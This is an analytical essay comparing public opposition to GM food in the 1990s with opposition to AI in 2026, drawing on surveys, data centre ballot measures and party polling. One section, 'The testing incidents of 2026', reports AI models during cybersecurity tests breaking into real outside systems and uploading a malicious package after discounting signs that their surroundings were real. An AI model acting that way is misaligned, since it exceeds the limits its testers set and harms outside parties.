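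The researchers then used data from the 1999 Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, which covered about 1,000 people in each of 17 countries. They sorted respondents by their answers to the statements that GM food would benefit many people and that it posed no risk to future generations.

| Group | Sees benefits | Sees risks | Share of respondents | Would encourage GM food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
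| "Sceptical" | No | Yes | 62% | 17% |
| "Trade-off" | Yes | Yes | 18% | 52% |
| "Relaxed" | Yes | No | 14% | 81% |
| "Uninterested" | No | No | 6% | 27% |

Support was 35 points higher among people who saw both benefits and risks than among the sceptics, but only 10 points higher among people who saw neither. On these figures, a campaign that convinced sceptics only that the food was safe would have left most of them opposed.

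Gaskell and colleagues also found that risk mattered less to people who saw no benefit. Among people who strongly agreed that GM food had benefits, predicted support was about 0.7 of a point lower on the answer scale for those who saw the most risk than for those who saw the least. Among people who saw no benefit, the difference was only about 0.3. The researchers interpret this to mean that people first ask what a new product is for, and weigh its risks only if they find an answer.

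But sceptics were already near the bottom of the scale and had little room to fall, which could explain part of that difference. The researchers warn that they arrived at their interpretation after seeing the data. The 62% figure also calls for caution because it excludes everyone who gave a neutral answer or didn't know. Of the more than 16,000 people surveyed, about half answered the questions on GM food, and only 4,524 remain in the table. Some sceptics may also have answered "no benefit" to express distrust, since sceptics trusted the government, industry and shops less than the trade-off group did and were more pessimistic about technology in general.

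Two comparisons support this explanation. Newspapers had also reported that mobile phones might damage the brain, especially in children, but sales kept rising because people found the phones useful. When the same survey ran in the United States, 69% of respondents agreed that GM foods were useful, compared with 46% in Europe.

People also seem more willing to accept the risks of genetic engineering in medicine than in food. Gaskell divided respondents into supporters who saw no risk, supporters who saw risk and accepted it, and opponents, and excluded anyone who fitted none of these groups. Among the rest, 53% opposed GM food, up from 39% in 1996, but only 13% opposed medicines made with engineered bacteria, such as insulin. Another 47% supported these medicines despite seeing a risk, while 40% supported them and saw none. A patient who needs insulin has much more reason to accept some uncertainty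 than a shopper looking at a longer-lasting tomato.

However, people did not always support applications with a useful purpose. The survey described animal cloning as a way to get milk for making medicines and vaccines, and Europeans still rejected it on average, though they moderately supported cloning human cells to treat patients. Usefulness alone does not explain these views, and respondents' answers on whether each application was morally acceptable suggest that moral judgments also mattered.

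### People who say they would never accept it

In the summer of 2013, Scott, Inbar and Rozin asked a sample of Americans whether they opposed genetically engineering plants and animals, and whether it should be "prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks" (*Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, 2016). Of the 803 who gave consistent answers, 64% were opponents, and 71% of those opponents agreed with that statement. So nearly half of the 803 claimed that no evidence about consequences would change their minds.

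The researchers linked this position to disgust. Respondents imagined people eating GM tomatoes, apples, tuna and milk, and rated their disgust from 1 to 9. Absolute opponents averaged 5.5, other opponents 4.4 and supporters 2.6. The researchers also asked the same people about fishing methods that kill dolphins, and 72% said they would ban them whatever the consequences. On that issue, anger rather than disgust distinguished the absolute opponents from the rest. Scott and colleagues think food is different because people worry about contamination and unnaturalness in what they put in their bodies.

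In *No Absolutism Here*, Gray and Schein (2016) replied that the supposed absolutists simply thought GM food was harmful. In their reanalysis, perceived harm explained 30 times as much of the variation in these people's moral judgments as disgust did, and disgust no longer predicted those judgments once they controlled for harm and anger. They called the original finding "empty absolutism" because, they argued, people were answering a hypothetical question they didn't really entertain. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2016) rejected the criticism in *Gray & Schein's (2016) Objections Are Theoretically and Statistically Faulty*. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, they later reported the same stated indifference to consequences in nationally representative samples, among 93% of opponents in France and 87% in Germany.

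Asking a similar question in more countries doesn't clarify what people mean by their answers. Someone who firmly believes that GM food causes illness may be unable to suppose, for the sake of a survey, that the risks are minor. If so, they may agree to a ban because they don't accept the question's premise. Scott and colleagues' figures are consistent with this reading, because perceived risk predicted support for legal restrictions far more strongly than disgust did (standardised coefficients of 0.55 and 0.12).

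Reading arguments in favour of GM food did not change people's views much in a pilot study of 355 online workers. Some participants read and rated ten such arguments before giving their views, and 29% of them were absolute opponents, compared with 35% of those who gave their views first. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Such opponents can still have little political effect. Most American soybeans were already GM in 2013, and many people who wanted a ban were probably eating products made from them without knowing it.

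Opposition to AI looks less absolute. CBS News' September poll report, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), states in its full title that Americans want to slow development "but not stop it", and the same people were optimistic about what AI could do for science. People who want slower development are presumably weighing AI's risks against its benefits. Bullock and colleagues found moderate support in 2023 for outright bans, averaging 4.7 on a seven-point scale for AI smarter than humans and 4.8 for sentient machines. But they didn't ask whether people would support a ban regardless of the benefits, so these figures aren't comparable with the ones for GM food.

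### Why using AI has not reassured people

More than a billion people use AI, but in several countries and polls, opposition has grown as use has spread. In Australia, the share of people who think AI's risks outweigh its benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026, according to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that Americans were using AI more and liking it less. If Europeans rejected GM food because it did nothing for them, we would instead expect opposition to AI to be mild and to weaken as more people find uses for it.

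The Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September 2026 surveyed 1,401 registered American voters. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

Americans' views of AI have not grown steadily more negative, however. The share telling Gallup (2026) that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The growth in use is also less certain than it sounds. In February, 63% of Americans had used AI but only 23% used it regularly, according to YouGov. In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), the share who never used it rose from 16% in February and March to 21% in June and July. Two surveys are too few to establish a trend, but they give no sign that familiarity was spreading quickly.

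The evidence on individual users is also mixed. Bullock and colleagues found that people with more exposure to AI, including news about it, saw slightly less risk and were less keen to slow it down, but YouGov had found in the same year that frequent users worried more. People who use AI also don't necessarily value it. They may use a chatbot because their employer expects it, or read an AI summary because a search engine put it at the top of the page.

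Gaskell and colleagues' findings explain part of the puzzle. They found that people who see benefits care more about risk, not less, because they have a reason to keep thinking about it. Someone who finds AI both useful and dangerous belongs in their trade-off group, where barely half supported GM food. Opinion in that group should also respond more to events, in either direction, than the sceptics' opinion did. The fall and rise in Gallup's polling is consistent with this.

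People also seem to give more weight to benefit when deciding whether they welcome a technology, and more weight to risk when deciding whether to restrict it. Gaskell and colleagues found that benefit mattered more than risk when people were asked whether to encourage GM food. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brauner and colleagues found that people's overall valuation of AI also depended more on perceived benefit (a coefficient of 0.67) than on perceived risk (−0.49). The same group's *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) also reports a greater weight for benefit. But when Scott and colleagues asked about legal restrictions on GM food, perceived risk was the strongest predictor and perceived benefit made no significant difference. The surveys differ in country, date and wording, so this pattern is tentative. If it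 holds, it would explain how someone can rely on a chatbot every day and still want the government to restrict the company that makes it.

Another possibility is that people enjoy AI's benefits privately while everyone shares the harms. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 adults found that in October 2025, 48.6% of Americans thought AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7% thought it that risky for the average American. Electricity is the clearest example of a shared harm. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 29% of respondents in one poll named higher electricity prices as their main concern as AI advances and 24% named blackouts, compared with 21% who named job losses. GM food had no equivalent, because shoppers who avoided it did not pay for other people's consumption.

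Many people don't expect AI to benefit them personally, though. In an Economist/YouGov poll that ended on 1 June 2026, 28% of Americans expected AI to have a somewhat positive effect on their own lives, the most common answer, but 35% expected a somewhat or very negative one, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It* (2026). By September, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that more people expected AI to harm their daily lives than to improve them. Gaskell's explanation may apply to these people much as it did to objectors to GM food, because they have seen the product and don't think it makes them better off.

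Fear for jobs gives people a more personal reason to object to AI than most shoppers had to object to GM food. Quinnipiac University polls found that the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Gallup's figure rose less, from 73% to 79%, but it rose 13 points among adults under 30. YouGov found that in May 2026 young people were more likely than older Americans to think AI would enrich everyone, and also more likely to worry that it would replace jobs they depend on.

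Fear for jobs cannot fully explain why people object to AI. Before 2025, Gallup had already found that about 75% of respondents expected job losses, so that fear changed much less over the period than the belief that AI does more harm than good. Lundgren and Tallberg found no difference between occupations in support for regulating AI, although some are far more exposed to automation than others. If fear for jobs does drive support for regulation, people must be worrying about the labour market as a whole, not only about their own jobs.

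Lack of choice is harder to test because pollsters seldom ask about it directly. Gaskell thought it was crucial in the case of GM food. Europeans could not avoid GM food without labels, and when supermarkets withdrew GM ingredients, people in British focus groups took this as proof that they had been eating something unsafe. Mobile phones were different because anyone could decline to buy one. People can likewise choose not to use a chatbot, but they cannot opt out of having an employer's software screen their job application or of sharing a power grid with a data centre.

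The available polls show that people doubt anyone is acting on their behalf. In May, 71% of Americans told YouGov that AI was developing too fast. Two-thirds told CBS News that government policy would certainly or probably not ensure appropriate use of AI, and large majorities thought companies were promoting AI use to gain power and replace workers. Slovic's raters judged a hazard more harshly when they could neither choose nor control it. A right to refuse AI in hiring, or a local vote on a data centre, would directly address that lack of choice and control.

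## How unease becomes organised opposition

In 1996 a third of Britons told pollsters that they opposed GM food, but supermarkets still sold it. By 1999 the figure was 51%, and the big chains had taken GM ingredients out of their own products. Opinion had become more hostile, but telling a pollster that you oppose a product does not by itself harm the company that sells it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 68% of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, but most of them have probably never been to a meeting about it. Backlash, meaning organised opposition strong enough to change what firms or governments do, needs people who will give their time to the cause. They must also be able to reach someone who has the power to make that change and a reason to use it.

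The process often starts with a trigger event, a publicised event that turns latent worry into attention and mobilisation, whether or not it shows the technology doing harm. How far the worry then spreads depends on the social amplification of risk, a concept Roger Kasperson, Paul Slovic and colleagues introduced in 1988. Most people hear about a hazard from newspapers, campaigners, companies and officials, any of whom can make it seem larger or smaller than specialists think it is. The reaction can also have effects, such as lost sales or new rules, that people may take as further evidence of danger.

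### Soya, a sheep and the supermarkets

The American soya was a good trigger for opposition because it went unlabelled into many processed foods, so shoppers could not avoid it. Dolly the sheep, cloned from an adult, was less directly relevant because she was not meant as food. But she showed people what biologists could now do, at a time when mad cow disease had already led them to doubt official assurances about food.

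Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM food rose by almost 20 points in France and Britain, and by at least 10 points in most other EU countries. It barely rose in the Netherlands, although the Dutch had also heard about GM soybeans and Dolly the cloned sheep, so these events cannot have been enough on their own. Newspapers also wrote more about GM food in these years, focusing on its risks and saying less about its benefits. The hostile tone seems to have mattered more than the amount of coverage. But the effect of the press is hard to isolate, because environmental groups stepped up their campaigns at the same time and editors tend to print what their readers already worry about.

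Monsanto sold its seed mainly to farmers in the Americas, so European shoppers could not boycott it directly, but they could easily switch supermarkets. Own-label biscuits carry the supermarket's name, so customers who thought them unsafe would blame the supermarket. Yet the supermarket gained almost nothing from the GM soya in them, because soya was a minor ingredient and any savings American farmers made from the seed barely affected the price of a packet. A chain that changed its recipe lost little, and once one had done so, its rivals had to explain why they had not. All the major supermarkets gave way between March 1998 and the spring of 1999.

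The chains' withdrawal then added to the alarm. People in British focus groups took it as proof that they had been eating something unsafe. Their conclusion was reasonable, but the withdrawal was misleading because the chains had learned nothing new about soya. They wanted to end an argument with their customers.

### How governments shaped the protests

Governments influenced how many people protested and how. *If You Plant It, They Will Come* (O'Brien, 2021) compares protest against GM crops in Britain and New Zealand between 1996 and 2016. Both governments favoured the technology, and people in both countries learned in 1997 and 1998 that shops were selling food made with unlabelled GM soya. New Zealand's government responded with a moratorium on releasing GM organisms, and in July 2000 it set up a Royal Commission. The commission recommended going ahead carefully, and the government then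 barred field trials until October 2003. Britain allowed 258 large field trials and ran a public consultation called "GM Nation?".

The British trials gave activists something to attack. O'Brien counts 50 occasions on which they destroyed crops in Britain and none in New Zealand, where the nearest equivalent was three attacks on laboratory trials. Most of the British raids were secret, but about a third were open, and the raiders often wore decontamination suits or costumes. Those who raided openly risked prosecution so that they could stay and explain their reasons, because people could dismiss secret damage as vandalism. New Zealand had few genetically modified crops in the ground, so the dispute there remained mostly urban and concerned what consumers were eating.

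Protest in New Zealand grew in the early 2000s despite the moratorium, as opponents of GM crops pressed the government to make it permanent. Its fixed expiry date gave them a deadline, and after they failed, active protest collapsed. British protest peaked in 1999 and fell as the government retreated from commercial planting, then fell more lastingly after 2003, when ministers settled for small research trials. A drop in protest is therefore a poor guide to who won, since it followed a defeat for protesters in New Zealand, while in Britain it came after they had got much of what they wanted.

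O'Brien nevertheless counts both campaigns as successes, because neither country went on to large-scale commercial growing. He thinks the campaigners won enough public legitimacy to make adoption unviable. That may be right, but two countries are too few to separate the effect of protest from other things that discouraged planting, including shops' reluctance to sell the harvest. The link between trial fields and crop raids is more certain, because activists needed fields to raid.

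### Distrust and the five phases of regulation

Protest is only one way a technology comes to legislators' attention. Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and Mayer (2024), in *How Distrust is Driving Artificial Intelligence Regulation in the European Union*, divide the process into five phases. In the first, laissez-faire, firms develop and sell the technology while politicians leave it alone. In the awareness phase, people begin to notice and discuss its effects, and officials apply existing rules. Politicisation begins when politicians decide that the technology poses risks that may need new rules. Lobbying peaks in the regulation phase, and in the last phase, cool-off, authorities apply and enforce what legislators have agreed. Guitton and colleagues believe that very few issues return to laissez-faire once politicians have taken them up, so they concentrate on the step from awareness to politicisation.

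They argue that distrust turns unease into organised opposition. They define distrust as a confident expectation that something will go wrong, which is stronger than a lack of trust. Their evidence is a set of case histories that examine the reasons politicians and other public figures gave for acting. Early aeroplanes crashed so often that the American public was reluctant to fly and investors were reluctant to pay for aircraft. The industry itself lobbied for the federal rules that Congress passed in 1926. Nobody had fallen ill from GM food, but distrust of it became distrust of Monsanto and of American corporations generally. The Confédération Paysanne, a French farmers' group, widened a dispute about health and the environment into one about industrial lobbies capturing agriculture.

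Guitton and colleagues find little sign that European politicians took up AI before 2016, even though Stephen Hawking had warned in 2014 that it could end mankind. In March 2016 a program from Google's DeepMind beat a champion at the board game Go, years before experts had expected it. Later that month Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that it withdrew after 16 hours because of its offensive posts. Neither event did much damage but, as with soya and Dolly, politicians started to act after an event they could point to.

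The case for distrust as the cause is weaker than the case for the phases. Guitton and colleagues sometimes infer distrust from the fact that regulators acted, which makes the argument partly circular. Their cases include aviation, GM crops, AI and online disinformation, which all ended in regulation, so they cannot show how often distrust fails to lead to regulation. GM crops also did not go through the phases in order. The EU adopted its first directive on releasing GM organisms in 1990, six years before the soya arrived, and the fiercest political conflict came afterwards. A legislature that has already passed a law on AI may therefore still face the main political conflict over it.

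### Data centres as a target

Data centres have given opposition to AI a physical target, though AI has had no single event like the arrival of the soya. They house the computers that train and run AI models, along with much of the rest of the internet, and the newest are enormous. Gradient Flow, a technology newsletter, describes one complex in Port Washington, Wisconsin, that takes 1 minute and 42 seconds to pass at 70 miles an hour. Neighbours put up with the noise and construction, while the benefits go to users and companies elsewhere. A car factory has workers and suppliers who will speak up for it, but a data centre employs few people once it is finished, and its defenders are mostly utilities, developers and AI companies. Some local officials also signed nondisclosure agreements that stopped them from telling residents who the developer was or how much electricity it wanted. That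 secrecy caused some of the same resentment as the missing labels on soya.

Opposition to data centres has spread quickly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the share of Americans who opposed new ones in their area rose from 49% in February and March 2026 to 61% in June and July. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, has identified 843 opposition groups in 49 states, all except Hawaii, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). A petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures.

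On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, as quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

Of the 41 measures, voters approved 27 that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). CNBC, by contrast, described all 41 as proposed restrictions. The 27 approved measures included five complete bans, twelve partial bans, three six-month moratoriums in Maine, zoning rules, and requirements for a public vote on large projects. Nine of the 41 votes were non-binding.

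The results are lopsided partly because of where the votes took place. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives (Mahoney 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*), so opponents were already organised in many of these towns. Ohio alone had 21 of the measures, but opposition there extends well beyond the towns that voted. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell 2026) cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres.

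Local opposition has also stopped projects without a ballot. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. The count for the second quarter fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, though TechSpot notes that these made up more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch had begun to track in that period. Both totals include delayed projects, which may still go ahead. The firm Relae counted only cancellations. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports that Relae found community pushback ended 16 projects worth an estimated $64 billion in the third quarter, up from seven projects a year earlier. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and stopped four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

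Politicians have changed position too. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, endorsed an audit of data centre development after his opponent called him too sympathetic to the industry. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, who had generally supported data centres, signed an order restricting them after similar criticism from a Republican. New York and Texas have paused permits for large sites, and some Democrats in Congress want a national moratorium. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that several governments now act before any developer has applied. Both firms and governments have changed what they do, so the opposition to data centres already counts as a backlash.

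### What data centre opponents object to

It is less clear that the opposition to data centres is a backlash against AI. In a Gallup poll that The Washington Times (2026) reported in May, half of those who opposed a local data centre mentioned its effect on local resources, and 22% mentioned quality of life. Far more people opposed a data centre in their area than opposed a nuclear power station (53%). Slovic's raters dreaded nuclear power about as much as anything, so dread can hardly explain why data centres are so unpopular.

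Other polls also suggest practical motives. In the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, "water" and "power" were by far the most common words in both Republicans' and Democrats' answers. The researcher Andy Masley reviewed several polls and concluded that local environmental and economic harms drive the opposition more than scepticism about AI or dislike of big technology companies does, according to Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests*. Some opponents' concerns predate AI. Mahoney traces much of the current movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from a site belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI, and connects it to a long campaign for a say in where polluting industry goes.

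Gradient Flow instead treats the data centre as a proxy for whether people want AI to develop this fast and on these terms, and points out that people with no project nearby are also opposed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's results count against this explanation. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, while Americans' expectations of AI's effect on the country hardly changed. Among heavy AI users, 29% expected that effect to be negative, compared with 54% of non-users, but the two groups opposed a data centre at similar rates, 60% and 64%. If people saw the buildings mainly as a symbol of AI, these two attitudes should have moved together.

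Resentment of AI companies may still make the local disputes harder to settle, because residents who distrust the industry won't believe a developer that promises to pay for its own grid connection. But practical grievances are open to bargaining. In the University of Virginia's survey, most of the people who opposed a local data centre, or had no opinion, said they would accept a few thousand dollars for their support, though some refused any sum. Many opponents therefore seem open to compensation, unlike the people who told Scott and colleagues that they would ban GM food however great its benefits. However, it is easier to name a sum in a survey than to take a company's money in front of the neighbours.

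Local officials now hold roughly the position that supermarkets held in 1998. They answer to the people who are angry, and they can refuse a data centre without giving up anything their residents use, since a chatbot works equally well from one in another state. But a data centre can bring in far more money than any supermarket earned from GM soya. Microsoft expected to pay about $19.6 million in property tax for 2026 in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, a village of around 28,000 people. Some places will keep accepting data centres, and a ban in one town may only move the computers to another. When the European chains withdrew GM ingredients, they removed most of the market for them in supermarket food. American towns would have to refuse data centres in very large numbers to limit the total amount of computing.

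### The testing incidents of 2026

People who fear that humans could lose control of AI have had something closer to a trigger event. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described the exercise as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no evidence that the models had tried to conceal their actions. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

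These incidents are much stronger evidence of danger than the soya or Dolly, neither of which showed that GM food could hurt anyone. A model that acts outside the limits its testers thought they had set is a small example of what safety researchers have been warning about. But the incidents are weaker trigger events. The soya was in food that people had already eaten and fed to their children, whereas the break-ins happened to companies, during tests that most people would struggle to picture. Anthropic could also describe its own as the result of a mistake that it had found and reported, and people had no shop to complain to or planning meeting to attend.

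It is hard to tell whether the incidents changed public opinion. Annenberg found that views of AI were stable, but its survey ended on 19 July, before the first disclosure. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, reported a surge of public attention to AI risk in September, but some of that attention was due to a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month with a warning about human extinction. Similarly, several alarming stories appeared in Europe within a year in 1996 and 1997, and nobody could say how much each had affected public opinion.

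The groups that might turn such incidents into a campaign were small not long before. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, published in late 2025, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US said the group's protests drew so few people because those who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". A handful of activists had gone on hunger strike, one of them outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Transformer found little cohesion between these activists, Hollywood writers who had gone on strike over AI, and communities protesting against data centres. Some people in AI safety didn't want an alliance because they thought other opponents of AI misunderstood the facts, for example about how much water data centres use.

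That separation may be narrowing. Gradient Flow reports that environmentalists, labour populists, social conservatives and AI safety advocates increasingly want slower development, though for different reasons. Europe's campaign against GM crops also joined groups with different motives, including consumer organisations, farmers and religious groups, but they could all support keeping GM crops out of fields and shops. By contrast, a town that blocks a data centre over electricity bills has got what it wanted and has no obvious reason to demand limits on how companies train their models.

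### Why boycotts have less grip

A boycott of GM food was easy to join, because a shopper could buy a different packet of biscuits and lose nothing. Giving up AI is harder for anyone who finds it useful, and the easiest substitute for one company's chatbot is another's. A campaign such as QuitGPT can therefore hurt OpenAI while sending customers to competitors that train similar models. People who use a chatbot for free have no payments to withhold, and those who encounter AI through an employer or a bank never chose to buy it.

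The businesses that buy AI are the nearest equivalent of the supermarkets, since they have brands to protect and could cancel a contract. GM soya saved a supermarket so little that a few angry customers outweighed the saving, but a firm that expects AI to reduce its wage bill has a reason to put up with complaints. Customer pressure is more likely to work where AI adds little for the firm and customers care strongly about human work, as they may with illustration or fiction.

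### Low priority, rising attention

In mid-2026 AI ranked only 29th of 39 election issues. Politicians know that someone can hold a firm opinion about AI and still vote on the price of groceries. This makes national legislation harder to pass, but it is weak evidence about what will happen next. Most Europeans had barely heard of GM technology in the 1980s, and their governments had almost no rules for it until 1990. Data centres went from a minor matter to an issue in governors' races within about two years. Even so, Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, reports that many people were still unsure about data centres or unfamiliar with them, although views had worsened between January and September.

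The November elections are also weak evidence of voters' views on AI. Sherrod Brown made data centres central to his campaign in Ohio, called his Republican opponent "the face of data centers", and won a seat in the Senate. But Democrats did well across the country that night, so he might have won on other issues. The local measures are better evidence because people were voting only on data centres.

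September's surge of attention concerned extinction and loss of control, which towns cannot usefully vote on. The data centre bans that voters passed in November will stay in force until someone repeals them, even if the public loses interest. People who became worried about loss of control in September have no such rule, and depend on national politicians to take up the issue before attention moves elsewhere.

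## Division between parties and between countries

People who fear losing control of AI need national politicians to act. That will be harder if one American party supports AI because the other opposes it. This did not happen with GM crops. Democrats and Republicans held similar views of GM food, while Europe and the United States adopted such different rules that they ended up in a trade dispute. AI already divides American voters by party more than GM food did, and it has set off a race for power between countries, which GM crops never did.

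### American parties and GM food

Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studied why people disagree about risks, published data in 2015 showing that Americans on the left and the right saw similar risks in GM food. Those who did better on a test of scientific reasoning saw slightly less risk, whatever their politics, but scores explained less than 2% of the variation in answers. The Pew Research Center also found that neither ideology nor religion made a meaningful difference. Other personal characteristics explained very little either, so Kahan regards the variation as mostly noise.

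Kahan goes further and concludes from this that most Americans have no opinion of GM food to measure. They eat enormous quantities of it without realising. They will answer a pollster who asks whether it worries them, but they may have formed that view only because they were asked. If he is right, many of the 64% of Americans whom Scott and colleagues classed as opponents had hardly thought about the subject before the survey.

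A committed minority of Americans does have an opinion about GM food. Some shoppers pay more for food with a non-GMO label, and campaigners won a federal labelling law. But most voters ignored the issue, so a senator had little to gain by taking sides. The lack of a party divide therefore reflected indifference more than agreement, and it did not lead to restrictions. Kahan accepts that in Europe, by contrast, the controversy was bitter and set people with opposing cultural outlooks against each other.

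### How far the parties differ on AI

The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, about a quarter thought the pace about right, and 8% thought it too slow. The table compares the survey's results by party with those from YouGov's September poll and from *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September.

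| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 | *Trump and AI* |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow |
| The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 | YouGov |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy | 86% | 18% | 68 | *Trump and AI* |

Majorities in both parties think AI is moving too fast and want safety to come first, though Democrats feel more strongly about it. The gap between the parties becomes very large only when the question mentions Donald Trump, and even then most Republicans have not endorsed his AI policy. In the same poll, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% were not sure.

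About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said so about protecting workers. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both, but Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with China, and Democrats about limiting environmental harm. The parties disagreed about these issues long before chatbots, and their voters have carried those disagreements over to AI.

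Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Pew Research Center (2026) had found in July that 51% agreed with neither party's AI policies. Polls that September differed on which party was ahead. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports a New York Times/Siena poll that put the Republicans ahead by 42% to 40%, a lead within the margin of error. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant advantage for the Democrats. Voters would have given more consistent answers if they had already divided by party on AI.

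Kahan's criticism of polls on GM food partly applies to polls on AI. Most people have at least heard of AI, and thousands have voted on data centres, so their worry is not just a product of polling. But people can say that AI is developing too fast without having to give anything up. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same people were split over whether the country should slow down to reduce that risk if it might then fall behind. Many Americans seem to have firm feelings about AI but no settled view on what to give up to reduce its risks.

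### What could make AI a party issue

Trump could make AI a party issue by persuading the Republicans who are still unsure. He opposes slowing development because he thinks China would gain, and in September he attacked "doomers" online. If his voters come to see worry about AI as a Democratic position, the share of Republicans who say AI is developing too fast should fall while the Democratic share holds or rises. That had not happened by the autumn. Rothschild found that other Republicans had more nuanced views than Trump and that Democrats had no common plan, so voters have few clear positions to copy. Trump may also change his position, since by November he was telling reporters that the United States and China needed some joint limits on AI.

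Campaign money might also divide the parties, but so far it has caused more conflict inside them. AI investors and executives gave heavily in 2026 to super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, drew much of its money from people connected with OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says the industry groups want to block state AI rules and punish the legislators who promote them. A rival network, Public First, supports regulation.

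The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, where each party chooses its candidates, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI bill and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. Bores lost, but told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". The candidates were all Democrats, so the race gave voters no reason to link either view of AI with a party.

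The groups were more careful in the general election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes this change to a backlash in both parties. Only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans the groups backed lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), which also counts the cryptocurrency industry's committees, finds that most of the two industries' money in competitive races went to losing candidates. Democrats did well everywhere on election night, so these results don't prove that AI money repelled voters.

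Candidates may still conclude that it does. If Democrats regularly refused the industry's money and Republicans regularly took it, voters would soon learn each party's position on the industry. The companies have good reason to prevent this, because they will need allies in Congress whichever party controls it.

### How Europe and America moved apart on crops

GM crops divided governments far more than they divided American voters. Bernauer (2003), in *Genes, Trade, and Regulation*, uses the term "regulatory polarisation" for the widening gap between countries that promote a technology and countries that restrict it. Western Europe and the United States had similar biotechnology policies in the mid-1980s, but these began to diverge at the end of the decade. By 2002, more than 50 GM varieties were on the American market, while the EU had approved very few. Canada and Argentina sided with the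 United States. Norway, Switzerland and much of Central and Eastern Europe followed the EU, and countries such as Japan, China and Brazil fell in between.

Bernauer explains Europe's strictness mainly by who was able to organise, and rejects two popular explanations, fear of technology and a wish to protect European farmers from imports. Europeans were angrier about GM food than Americans and trusted their regulators less, which strengthened the campaign groups and divided the biotechnology firms from the supermarkets and food processors. In the United States, farmers, processors and seed companies stayed united.

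Political structure then widened the difference. EU member states could adopt stricter rules of their own, which threatened to break up the common market in food. Governments that supported GM crops thought this would be worse for them than strict common rules, so they repeatedly accepted stricter rules. American states had much less freedom to restrict GM crops, because three federal bodies made most of the decisions. States have claimed more freedom to regulate AI and have already passed laws on frontier models, so Bernauer's account of why American rules on crops stayed loose may not apply to AI.

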